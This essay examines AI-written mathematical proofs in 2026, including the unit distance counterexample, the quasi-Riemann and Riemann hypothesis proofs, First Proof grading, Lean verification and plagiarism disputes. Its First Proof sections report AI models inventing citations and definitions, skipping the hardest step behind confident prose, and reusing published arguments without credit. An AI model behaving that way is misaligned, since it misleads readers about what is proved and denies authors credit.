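In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a flat surface. He showed that a square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that the number of pairs grows no faster than n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. OpenAI announced a counterexample on May 20, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).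 For arbitrarily large n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1+ε) pairs, for some fixed ε greater than zero.

Each point of the grid can be treated as a complex number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Two points are one unit apart when their difference has absolute value 1, so the construction needs a number system with many such differences. Erdős in effect used more and more primes in one number system, while the model used a fixed set of primes in larger and larger number systems, where each of those primes splits into more and more factors. Each factor allows a choice, and combining these choices produces a huge number of elements with absolute value 1. The points first form a lattice in a space of many dimensions, and the last step projects a piece of that lattice onto the plane.

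The model's proof used many primes, which had to be balanced carefully. After reading it, Will Sawin saw that a single prime was enough. The rewritten version, which uses 101 in its worked example, takes a few pages. It gives an exponent of about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, only slightly above 1 but enough to refute the conjecture. The mathematicians also related the argument to earlier work, including published constructions of such number systems.

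Some of the clarity came from AI. Arul Shankar thought the original was quite well written, and OpenAI's staff had already improved its presentation with Codex. Wood called the argument beautiful. She believed that if someone had asked the same experts a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's. Nobody had a reason to ask them, since most people believed Erdős. Her guess is hard to test, but it suggests that the model's contribution was more the decision to look in an unlikely place than an idea beyond human reach.

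Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, judged the proof by whether it had taught people anything new about the subject. He gave a qualified yes, because the proof showed that number theory is more relevant to such geometric questions than anyone had suspected, but it introduced none of the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed.

Kontorovich said that about a week after the unit distance result, human mathematicians used its techniques to refute the sum-product conjecture as well. The conjecture held that for any finite set of numbers, either the set of all sums of two of them or the set of all products of two of them must be nearly as large as the square of the original set's size. *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026) cites the rewritten proof. This reuse is the best evidence for Wood's argument in any of these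 cases, because people had to understand how the construction worked before they could apply it to another problem. They might also have managed it from the original proof, which was unusually readable for an AI proof.

### What the quasi-Riemann theorem says about primes

The October release contained a much larger result. To follow it, one needs the Riemann zeta function, which ties the whole numbers to the primes:

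ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … = the product, over all primes p, of 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ)

The formula works when the real part of s is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function to other complex numbers. The extended function has infinitely many zeros whose real part lies between 0 and 1. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all of these zeros have real part 1/2.

The number of primes below x is roughly x divided by its natural logarithm, and number theorists have a more accurate estimate. The true count swings above and below that estimate, and each zero with real part β contributes a swing of size about x^β. If every zero has real part 1/2, the error is about the square root of x. Before October, nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1, which would cause swings almost as large as x.

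OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that no zeros have real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetric about the line at 1/2, so none have real part below 1/8 either. Leech and colleagues note that the theorem rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. It follows that the error in the prime count is at most about x^(7/8).

For x = 10⁴⁰, there are about 10³⁸ primes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theorem limits the error to around

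(10⁴⁰)^(7/8) = 10³⁵,

or one part in a thousand. The full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to around 10²⁰. The theorem also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern how primes spread out among, for example, the possible last digits.

Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that, in a sense, most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from this weaker theorem. Quanta's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes how specialists worked through the proof.

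### What specialists learned from the proof

Number theorists learned that their expectations had been wrong. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called the result a strong intermediate one that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH" (the Riemann hypothesis). They had also expected to need new concepts, but Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech described the proof as a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas. He and Radziwiłł had developed some of those ideas for a different problem, and Dunn had not expected to see them here.

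On October 23, Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* reported that Dunn believed a companion manuscript, which has 11/12 in place of 7/8, was correct. But he and others were still trying to understand why the model's arguments worked and how far the method could go.

The papers that followed used the theorem in different ways. *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) needs only its statement. The constant Λ measures how close the Riemann hypothesis comes to failing, since the hypothesis is true exactly when Λ is at most 0. The best earlier bound was 0.2. The new paper assumes that there are no zeros above 7/8, combines this with other estimates and reaches 0.13963. It states that nobody examined the 7/8 theorem's proof or formalization for this purpose. Khan's argument describes this kind of work well,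 because using the theorem's statement does not require knowing where it came from.

*Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) could not have been written that way. It lowers the boundary below 7/8 by keeping the model's exact formulas and changing the lengths of certain sums, so someone had to find out which parts of the proof could be changed. OpenAI's Codex helped search for better bounds. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026) gives another argument, in the number system of the square grid. Its final estimate has the exponent 599/600, which is far weaker than 7/8. A person had the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof, and the person then improved it.

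A third, more concrete use appears in *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026), which examines the gap between n⁸ and (n + 1)⁸. This gap is roughly 8n⁷, or 8x^(7/8) with x = n⁸, which is about the size of the new error bound. The paper also urges caution about the release, partly because translation into Lean is not always reliable. This is less of a worry for the 7/8 theorem than for most, since Leech and colleagues found that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the zeta function.

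### The Riemann hypothesis, proved and not yet explained

On November 20, six weeks after the October release, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself and the matching statement for Dirichlet L-functions. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Maier (2026) describes him as a junior fellow of the Harvard Society of Fellows who now works at Anthropic.

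Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Kai Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Alpöge first put the length of a written version at over 250,000 pages, but later admitted that this was a joke. Landymore (2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

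The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics, certified the result within a day. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses full confidence that the proof is correct. It is hard to think of a better test for Khan and Wood, since the theorem is about as certain as a theorem can be, yet nobody could explain the whole proof.

People do know the proof's outline. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the proof first shows that certain combinations of sums over primes stay below a bound close to the square root of x over very long ranges of x. A zero to the right of the line at 1/2 would push such a combination above the bound somewhere in those ranges, so no zeros lie to the right. Symmetry then rules out zeros to the left. Specialists understand these last two steps well. All the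 difficulty is in proving the bound, which draws on several large areas of modern number theory.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has tried to write out the rest for human readers. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from the bound and reduces the bound to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), dated December 2, gives a shorter derivation but also leaves the key arithmetic estimate unproved. The Lean proof is unconditional, but the readable accounts still depend on steps found only in the Lean code.

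For many purposes, it does not matter whether people understand the proof. Anthropic, explaining an earlier result about the zeta function, pointed out that many theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians who use those theorems can now drop the assumption without reading the proof, and here Khan is right. The bound of 0.13963 on Λ also became obsolete. The Riemann hypothesis implies that Λ is at most 0, and Brad Rodgers and Terence Tao had already proved that Λ cannot be negative, so it is exactly 0.

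The 7/8 theorem lost most of its value as a bare fact in the same way, though its method may have kept more. The theorem also applies to a family of functions that the announced November theorems do not cover, the Hecke L-functions of a certain number system. Anyone who hopes to extend either result to more functions has to understand why the proof works or ask a machine that can extend it.

Being certain that the proof is correct has not made people less curious about it, either. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that when Thorne, a number theorist, spoke about the proof in Cambridge, the audience packed the lecture theater.

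### Could AI do the understanding as well?

Aaronson expected practical uses once people understood the new ideas, and he took this as a reason to keep human understanding at the center of mathematics. He made an exception for anyone happy to leave the understanding and the applications to AI too. This exception is the hardest point for Wood, because if understanding is valuable for the further results it leads to, and AI can get those results by itself, the practical reason for people to understand the proofs disappears.

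There is already some evidence that AI can build on a proof before people understand it. Four other papers in the October release cite the 7/8 theorem, so the model had built on it before outside mathematicians could read it. In the later follow-ups, people and AI both contributed, and people still chose the direction. Nobody knows how long that will last, and it would be unwise to base the case for human understanding on it.

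Wood's argument can also rest on her first premise, which is, like Thurston's, that the purpose of mathematics is understanding. A machine that proves more theorems does not change that purpose. None of these cases proves this premise, but many specialists act as if they share it. Henry Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, responded to an AI proof that went beyond a theorem of his from 2016. He presumed the proof was correct, since there was supposedly a Lean version, and expected to need some time to digest it.

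The October release included a model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked toward proving the conjecture for years. The model's proof uses a strange new construction, and Moshkovitz still thinks there may be another proof that uses a more natural one.

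## Can mathematicians check and assess proofs written by AI?

Some of the people Tang and Zhao interviewed said it is hard to tell whether an AI-written proof is correct and which earlier work it uses, because such proofs often lack proper citations and thorough explanations. Wood had told The Harvard Crimson in September, when she joined the Advisory Group, that AI output often includes plagiarism, presents ideas unclearly and leaves the scientific process undocumented, and that usually no human is willing to take responsibility for it.

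A proof can have any of these faults without the others. A plagiarized proof, for example, may be correct and easy to read. Wood's list leaves out the most obvious fault, a wrong argument, which is the one computers detect best.

### How First Proof graded AI-written proofs

Much of the evidence comes from First Proof, which Williams runs with Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, Nikhil Srivastava of Berkeley and Rachel Ward of the University of Texas at Austin. For the first batch, in February 2026, the organizers posted ten problems online and gave everyone a week to try them, with no formal grading. They soon found that some of the solutions were nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company first thought its proof for the second problem was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading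 the organizers' commentary and other people's analysis.

For the second batch, the organizers ran all the tests themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematicians contributed problems they had solved but not published, and first tried them on several AI models with a 30-minute limit. The models solved none of the ten problems the organizers finally chose. The organizers had dropped two other candidates because AI found that their answers followed quickly from published work.

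Each system then had 24 hours for all ten problems, with no human help. The editors hid the systems' identities behind random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each solution to two or three specialists. The referees chose from four grades:

- **Essentially flawless:** any remaining disagreement is about style.
- **Minor revisions:** there are a few errors that someone can readily correct.
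- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but a flaw in carrying it out needs significant work.
- **Reject:** nobody can clearly salvage the strategy.

When referees were unsure whether an error was minor or major, they had to count it as minor if a mathematician in the field could fix it without anyone needing to review the correction. The organizers also told referees not to grade a correct and comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. A pass (either of the top two grades) therefore shows that the mathematics was right or nearly right, but not that a journal would have accepted the paper.

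One of the four systems was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt for each problem. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call an AI model many times, divide up the work and check the results. Two of them, ProofCouncil and the UCLA Moonshot Harness, relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Momus, from Princeton, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passes | Cost of the run |
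|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil submitted only nine solutions because OpenAI's service returned errors on the sixth problem. The organizers thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have earned the top grade on that problem. Technical trouble also corrupted at least four of Momus's calls to the model.

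Altogether, 17 of the 39 solutions (44%) passed. UCLA's harness cost about 41 times as much as a plain query to its underlying model but produced the same number of passing solutions, so extra checking by AI did not reliably improve results.

### How the wrong proofs went wrong

The referees often found that AI solutions explained the routine parts of an argument meticulously but passed quickly over the hardest step. A reader who skims pages of careful work may then trust the one paragraph that needed the most care. On the eighth problem, ChatGPT's writing was generally lucid, but at the crucial point it offered a vague paragraph about standard arguments and cited important works unrelated to the claim.

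Some of the AI-written proofs contained invented citations. For the fourth problem, Larry Guth of MIT asked for a proof about maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem, attributed it to a numbered proposition in one of Guth's earlier papers, and deduced the answer in a few lines. Guth's paper contains no such theorem. On the tenth problem, Momus made up a definition of the central concept and cited a paper written before anyone had defined that concept in the required setting.

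Other errors were much harder to see. The fifth problem was to determine whether an equation with a random force has at most one invariant measure, a probability distribution that stays the same as the system evolves. ChatGPT cited a published result as if it held for every starting state, but it holds only for almost every one, and the difficulty of the problem lies entirely in the exceptions. The referees thought a non-specialist would struggle to spot the mistake.

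All three referees rated ProofCouncil's solution to the same problem essentially flawless. The argument differed from the human proof and established something slightly stronger along the way. Both systems relied mainly on the same model, so a mathematician cannot judge a proof by the reputation of the system that wrote it.

An answer could pass without being complete. The third problem asked for which probabilities p a certain inequality about weighted coin flips always holds. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/k for every positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It also found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. This left many values undecided, but the contributors' own solution was also partial, covering p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. The referees judged ProofCouncil's mathematics correct and new.

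### Later models make fewer errors

These results are for the public models of May 2026, and later models have done better. In October, First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems with human solutions of up to 12 pages. The organizers gave wrong answers negative scores so that a system would score higher by leaving a problem blank than by answering it incorrectly (First Proof, 2026).

ProofCouncil, now built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten, and Astra alone solved seven for only $36. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, MerLean solved four, Anthropic's Siege solved three, and Humanize, which used the openly available model Kimi K3, solved none. These counts include solutions with small, easily corrected errors. The survey advises against combining the two batches into one success rate, since both the problems and the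 scoring had changed.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that another system, Ansatz, has since passed all ten problems of the second batch without web access. The paper notes that ten passes do not mean ten complete proofs, which fits what happened with ProofCouncil's answer about coin flips.

### What a Lean check establishes

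Lean can catch the errors in reasoning that the referees found, because an author cannot skip a step by calling it standard. An author also cannot fill a gap with a made-up citation, because the cited theorem needs a proof in Lean too, unless the author openly assumes it.

OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in August, but SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that people still have to compare each formal statement with the open problem and judge whether the result matters.

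The theorem about the Riemann zeta function from the October release is a good example. Its claim about ζ is short:

if the real part of s is greater than 7/8, then ζ(s) ≠ 0.

What this means in Lean depends on how the file defines ζ. OpenAI's file uses the definition in Lean's shared library, Mathlib, and that definition covers the extended function that number theorists care about. Suppose the file had instead defined ζ by its product over the primes. The product converges only when the real part of s is greater than 1, and Mathlib assigns the value 1 to an infinite product that does not converge. This false "zeta function" would equal 1 whenever the real part of s was between 7/8 and 1, so it would have no zeros there. Lean would then accept a fairly easy proof of a statement that looked like a historic theorem.

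The danger is small here because a number theorist can read the nine-line statement and look up Mathlib's definition. A theorem about objects that Mathlib does not yet include needs new definitions, and each one could contain a mistake. When Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the released formal statements matched the original problems.

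The same difficulty has appeared on Left to Solve, a website that invites people to use their AI agents to work on 45,232 open problems. Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), a critical blog post, notes that thousands of machine-accepted submissions still needed human adjudication in early December. Reviewers had already classified many as answers to the wrong question.

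A safer method is to choose the problems and write the formal statements before any AI system starts. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, takes this approach with 68 of Paul Erdős's open problems, which a system must prove or disprove in Lean. They gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the others solved none.

A paper can also contain claims that its Lean file omits. OpenAI counted top-line results when it reported how much of the October release it had formalized, so a manuscript might have a checked main theorem and unchecked consequences. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) tests a tool that compares a paper with its Lean code item by item and labels each item as formalized, statement only, partial or missing. With GPT-6 Sol, the tool correctly separated missing items from the rest in all 294 judgments (98 items,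 three times each). But in 22 judgments it labeled an item "partial" when the item was either fully formalized or had only its statement in Lean. AI can therefore do much of this comparison, though a careful reader would still want to check the labels.

### What needed repair in the October release

A wrong plus or minus sign led to the three withdrawals that Retraction Watch reported in October. Human readers easily miss such an error, but fully formalizing the argument would have exposed it.

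The 14 repaired manuscripts were less serious cases, since OpenAI could correct them without withdrawing them. They are more like the solutions that First Proof's referees sent back for revision than the ones they rejected. OpenAI keeps a history of changes alongside the papers, which matters for anyone who has built on an earlier version. Journal referees normally find such mistakes before publication, but the search for mistakes in the October release took place in public, after other mathematicians had begun to use the results.

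### Do AI proofs plagiarize?

First Proof's second problem strongly supports Wood's charge of plagiarism. It builds on the question of how long a paper strip one unit wide must be to make a Möbius band, a loop formed by giving the strip a half twist and joining its ends. In 2025, Richard Schwartz of Brown University published a proof that a smooth paper band must be longer than √3 (about 1.73) units, settling a conjecture from 1977. For First Proof, he wrote a variant in which a band made of triangles may stretch and shrink in certain ways, so nobody could simply quote his theorem.

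Three of the four systems solved the variant, all by adapting Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil followed parts of his paper line by line and kept his terms and even his labels B, T, D and H, but never cited him. UCLA's system cited two older papers but not his. One referee, evidently Schwartz himself, called this "pretty shocking". ChatGPT cited him only as background for a different part of the argument. All three solutions passed with minor revisions, though Abouzaid and colleagues thought a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's solution immediately if a person had submitted it.

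The first problem was less clear. Two solutions used a technique similar to one of the logician Dan Turetsky's but did not mention him. The referees thought it reasonably likely that the models had drawn on his work. A model may take an argument from its training data, find it in a web search or arrive at it independently, and the finished proof can look much the same in each case, so referees can establish that a citation is missing without knowing whether the model copied anything.

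Missing or wrong citations were common. The referees found them in six of ProofCouncil's nine solutions and nine of ChatGPT's ten. By October, First Proof's reviewers judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Citations have improved a good deal, but they still lag behind the mathematics, which Astra got right on seven problems.

### The dispute over sofic groups

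In August, mathematicians raised the same complaint about one of OpenAI's best-known results. A group, in mathematics, is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube or the ways of shuffling a deck of cards. A group G is sofic if shuffles of finite sets can imitate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. More exactly, for every finite set F of elements of G and every ε > 0, there must be a finite set of points and a way of assigning a shuffle of those points to each element of G so that:

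- for any g and h in F, carrying out the shuffles for h and then g agrees with the shuffle for gh on all but a fraction ε of the points;
- for any g in F other than the identity (the operation that does nothing), the shuffle moves all but a fraction ε of the points.

Every finite group is sofic, and so are many infinite ones. Mathematicians had long wondered whether all groups are. OpenAI's Astra constructed a group that is not sofic, and OpenAI published the result on August 1 with a Lean formalization.

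Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at the University of Cambridge, was stunned by the AI's proof until he studied it as he would a human's. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that he and some colleagues found that its key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. But OpenAI had said in its announcement that there had been no progress on the main result for the ten problems in at least a decade.

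Fournier-Facio blamed OpenAI's publicity, not its mathematicians, who he thought had done their best to credit these sources in the paper itself. The result combined known ideas, but Andreas Thom of Dresden University of Technology, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called it "creative and at the same time elementary".

OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results' correctness and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. It changed the wording of the announcement and promised small updates to the paper. Most readers would have taken the original wording to mean that the subject had stalled, which the two papers show was untrue. One could argue in its defense that there had been no progress on the main result, since nobody had found a non-sofic group before. The evidence supports a charge of misleading publicity more than one of plagiarism.

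Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University made a more serious complaint about another result in the same batch. He said that the proof of a new bound on packing spheres in high dimensions relied on an argument from a 2016 paper he had written with a collaborator, but presented the argument as new. He called this effectively plagiarism and said that it pointed to research misconduct. Neither the company's reply about correctness nor its Lean proof answered this charge, because checking a proof in Lean does not establish who first thought of the argument.

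In October 2025, OpenAI vice president Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of Erdős. SiliconANGLE reports that the model had instead found solutions in existing papers that Bloom, who maintains the list of problems, did not know about. The solutions were useful but not new, and Weil deleted the post.

### Can anyone follow the argument?

First Proof's referees disagreed with Wood's complaint about clarity in some cases but agreed with it in many others. On the seventh problem, some thought ChatGPT's solution was among the closest to how a mathematician would write. UCLA's solution to the same problem was correct but far too long, and it kept using "admissible" without defining it. The referees agreed that this solution would not meet publication standards.

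Correct proofs could also be hard to learn from. One referee wrote that ChatGPT's solution to the sixth problem followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". None of the solutions to the second problem had a diagram, though mathematicians in that subject rely on them. UCLA's solution to the ninth problem included an unnecessary explanation that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. In the October test, reviewers gave each solution a separate score for clarity, and about a third of the solutions from ProofCouncil, the best system, averaged below zero.

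Lean code has the same problem. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) studied 218 code submissions to Mathlib that reviewers had sent back for revision before accepting. Caldwell asked AI models to compare the first version of each with the accepted one on qualities other than correctness, such as clear structure and good use of the existing library. The best model preferred the accepted version 80.8% of the time, and the worst 63.5%. AI can therefore recognize better-written proofs to some extent, which may help people decide what to read or rewrite.

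Poor writing makes checking more expensive. In June, 30 referees met for two days to grade 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each. This comes to

(30 × 2) ÷ 39 ≈ 1.5

days of expert work per solution, while ChatGPT had charged about $12 to write one. At the same rate, the 722 manuscripts of the October release would take about 1,100 days. That is probably too low, since some of them are many times longer than 12 pages. Lean can reduce this work enormously when all people want to know is whether a theorem is true, but someone who wants to assess a paper's ideas still has to read it.

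### Who documents the work and answers for it?

Wood's remaining complaints are about how people use AI, which people could fix without a better model. First Proof published its prompts, costs, logs and referee reports, along with every solution, right or wrong. In February, OpenAI described a less orderly process. Its staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, had asked it to expand proofs after experts commented, and had picked the best of several attempts for some problems.

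Adamczewski and Bloom list what outsiders usually cannot learn about an announced result, drawing mostly on a July lecture by Terence Tao. Companies announce successes but not failures, and often do not say how much computing they used or how much people helped. It can also be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. In its October release, OpenAI did give the approximate number of problems it had tried and the average computing time. But it published prompts for only ten of the results, so readers could not see what it had told the model about the others. Wood's criticism is still mostly right on this point.

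Her last criticism applies less to OpenAI than to AI output in general. In August the company accepted responsibility for the correctness of its ten results, and in October it withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. It has declined to list people as authors on proofs that its system found, saying that this would misrepresent who did the work. That is honest, but it leaves the proofs without a human author, who would normally answer for the sources as well as the theorem and could explain the argument to anyone who asked.

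OpenAI released the October papers with a procedure for revisions and citations, and promised better citations and exposition in future releases. The rewritten proof about unit distances already goes further, because Wood and eight other mathematicians put their names to it.

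## What do mathematicians object to in how AI companies use and release mathematics?

Tang and Zhao report that Lorenzo Riva worries that AI models will plagiarize his research, and that he thinks authors should control "whether their papers are being used for training or not". Tomer Schlank has ethical concerns about using AI models to solve mathematical problems, because he thinks AI companies' profit motive conflicts with the pursuit of knowledge.

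### What the two objections would require of a company

Riva wants both credit and consent, and a company could satisfy one demand without the other. To give credit, it would have to make its models find and cite the papers whose ideas they use. To respect consent, it would have to know which papers are in its training data and leave out those whose authors object. A model trained only on papers whose authors had agreed could still repeat someone's argument without naming them. It could also copy from a paper that it found through a web search but was never trained on.

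Any consent rule must also cover authors who never respond. If companies need each author's permission, they must leave out these authors' work, including that of nearly all dead mathematicians. Allowing companies to use a paper unless its author refuses would keep most papers in, because most people never get around to refusing.

Neither rule would give authors control over their ideas. Copyright protects the wording of a paper but not the theorem in it or the method of proof. A model might still learn Riva's theorems from other people's papers, even if the company deleted everything he has written from its training data.

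Schlank's objection is harder to turn into a list of demands. He uses AI himself, so he is presumably not asking companies to stop selling it. A company could partly answer him by publishing things that don't help its sales, such as its failures, and by not choosing problems for publicity. He might have in mind cases like the race to solve Navier–Stokes. According to China Newsweek's Chinese-language article *Is Mathematics Being Destroyed?* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster criticized OpenAI for stepping up its effort only after it heard about his progress with Levent Alpöge.

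But mathematicians have always raced one another, and OpenAI spent several million dollars on computing for a proof that is now free to read. If Schlank thinks the profit motive is wrong in itself, then no release policy would satisfy him, and universities or governments would have to do this research instead.

### Does avoiding AI protect a mathematician's work?

AI companies can collect Riva's public papers even if he never uses a chatbot. Scientific American notes that almost every modern mathematics paper is free to read on the preprint server arXiv.

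Riva told the Crimson that the use of his work might depend on how much of the internet an AI is allowed to search. But searching is separate from training. A model searches by looking up pages when someone asks it a question, so a website can try to block it. Training happens earlier and changes the numbers inside the model that determine its answers, so blocking searches afterward does not remove what the model has already learned.

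Avoiding AI does protect unpublished work, since a mathematician who never uploads a draft doesn't have to wonder whether a model used it. Buckmaster had put unpublished drafts and derivations into OpenAI's coding tool, and China Newsweek reports that he suspected OpenAI's model had "peeked" at them. OpenAI denied this but admitted that it could not rule out an indirect role for user data in training. That admission is not evidence that the model used his drafts.

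Riva's choice also keeps him from publishing other people's ideas without credit, which is a real risk because AI-written proofs often omit their sources. It denies the companies his money and data as well, but one person's boycott makes no noticeable difference to them. Other mathematicians who shared these concerns have tried to act together.

### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met at Leiden University in the Netherlands to discuss the mechanization of mathematics. A working group of 16 spent the next eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) and published it on June 2, 2026. The declaration covers most of what Riva and Schlank later told the Crimson. More than 2,600 people have signed it, and the International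 Mathematical Union has endorsed it.

The working group began by stating the values it wanted to protect. It said that proofs should give both certainty and understanding, and that results should have authors who take credit for them and answer for their correctness. Nobody should need secret knowledge or a company's equipment to follow an argument, and mathematicians should decide for themselves which questions matter.

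The group took Riva's side on training data. It asked professional societies to insist that nobody use mathematical work for training without consent, and to write sample license agreements for authors. It also wanted publishing agreements to let authors opt out, which differs from requiring consent because it allows training unless the author objects. The new agreements would come too late for papers that companies have already collected.

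The group also explained why companies care about mathematics, which makes Schlank's objection easier to judge. Because computers can check formalized proofs, a company can generate enormous numbers of problems, let its model attempt them, and train the model on the attempts that pass. Companies hope a model trained this way will also reason better in other areas. They also use the results in advertising. These aims give a company good reason to want correct proofs, but much less reason to want proofs that people can learn from.

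The working group particularly criticized companies that announce results in press releases or blog posts without a paper that others can check. Harris (2026), a group member who teaches at Columbia University, wrote in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that industry publicity and uncritical reporting were giving people a distorted picture of what mathematics is for. Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology, who convened the group, told Scientific American that technology companies often keep key details private.

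OpenAI did something very similar on September 21, when it announced its 100-odd further results without the proofs in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For the 15 days until the October release, mathematicians working on well-known problems could not tell whether the results covered their problems.

The blogger profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, thought that the group described mathematicians' values well but that its recommendations did more to preserve the culture of mathematics than those values. The rule that only humans may be authors may be an example, since a proof is no less certain or enlightening when a machine is listed as its author. But the rule also ensures that somebody is responsible for the proof, which is one of the values on the group's list.

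The declaration's main weakness is that it cannot bind the companies. The working group acknowledged that mathematicians have a recognized voice in universities and public policy but not in corporate decisions. Most of the declaration's recommendations are for individual mathematicians, their organizations and governments. It asked for public research laboratories independent of industry. These would be the fullest answer to Schlank, but only governments and universities can provide them.

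### The Fields Medalists' declaration

Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 Fields Medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories range from Pierre Deligne, who received the medal in 1978, to Yu Deng, who received it this year. Terence Tao said the text grew out of conversations among the signatories within a week, and he conceded that they had no time for the kind of broad consultation that had gone into the Leiden Declaration (Cornelißen, 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*).

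The medalists' objection was narrower than the Leiden group's. They argued that AI companies harm mathematics when they use famous open problems as benchmarks, or tests of how good a model is. In their view, solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding, though they did not deny that AI could solve such problems.

Famous problems have usually been a good proxy because the people who solved them usually found a new method along the way. If a company wants only the solution, its model can produce a long proof that settles the question but teaches people little. The problem then stops attracting people who might have found something better while trying to solve it.

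Stanislav Smirnov of the University of Geneva, one of the signatories, told China Newsweek that two friends had compared mathematicians to laborers complaining about being replaced by an excavator. He answered that a better comparison was an excavator at an archaeological dig, where it is faster but may destroy objects that slower workers would have preserved. Smirnov also understood why companies had turned to famous problems, since their models had become so strong that suitable tests were hard to find.

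The comparison holds only partly, because an excavator destroys an artifact for good, whereas people can still study a problem after a machine has solved it and look for a better proof. But they may lose the motivation to do so, since a second proof usually brings much less recognition than the first.

Tao's signature drew particular attention. In *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, a September 14 article for Scientific American, Howlett recalls that Tao had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. Shortly before the declaration, Tao called the video "that infamous advertisement" and wrote that the situation had become much worse. He thought companies were racing to build powerful autonomous systems whether or not the systems had value to society.

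### Why Gowers did not sign

The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, also a Fields Medalist, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, began with a story that supports the medalists. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which for third powers implies that the difference between two positive cubes is never itself a cube. He wrote down the cubes and subtracted each from the next, then did the same with the differences:

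1, 8, 27, 64, 125

7, 19, 37, 61

12, 18, 24

6, 6

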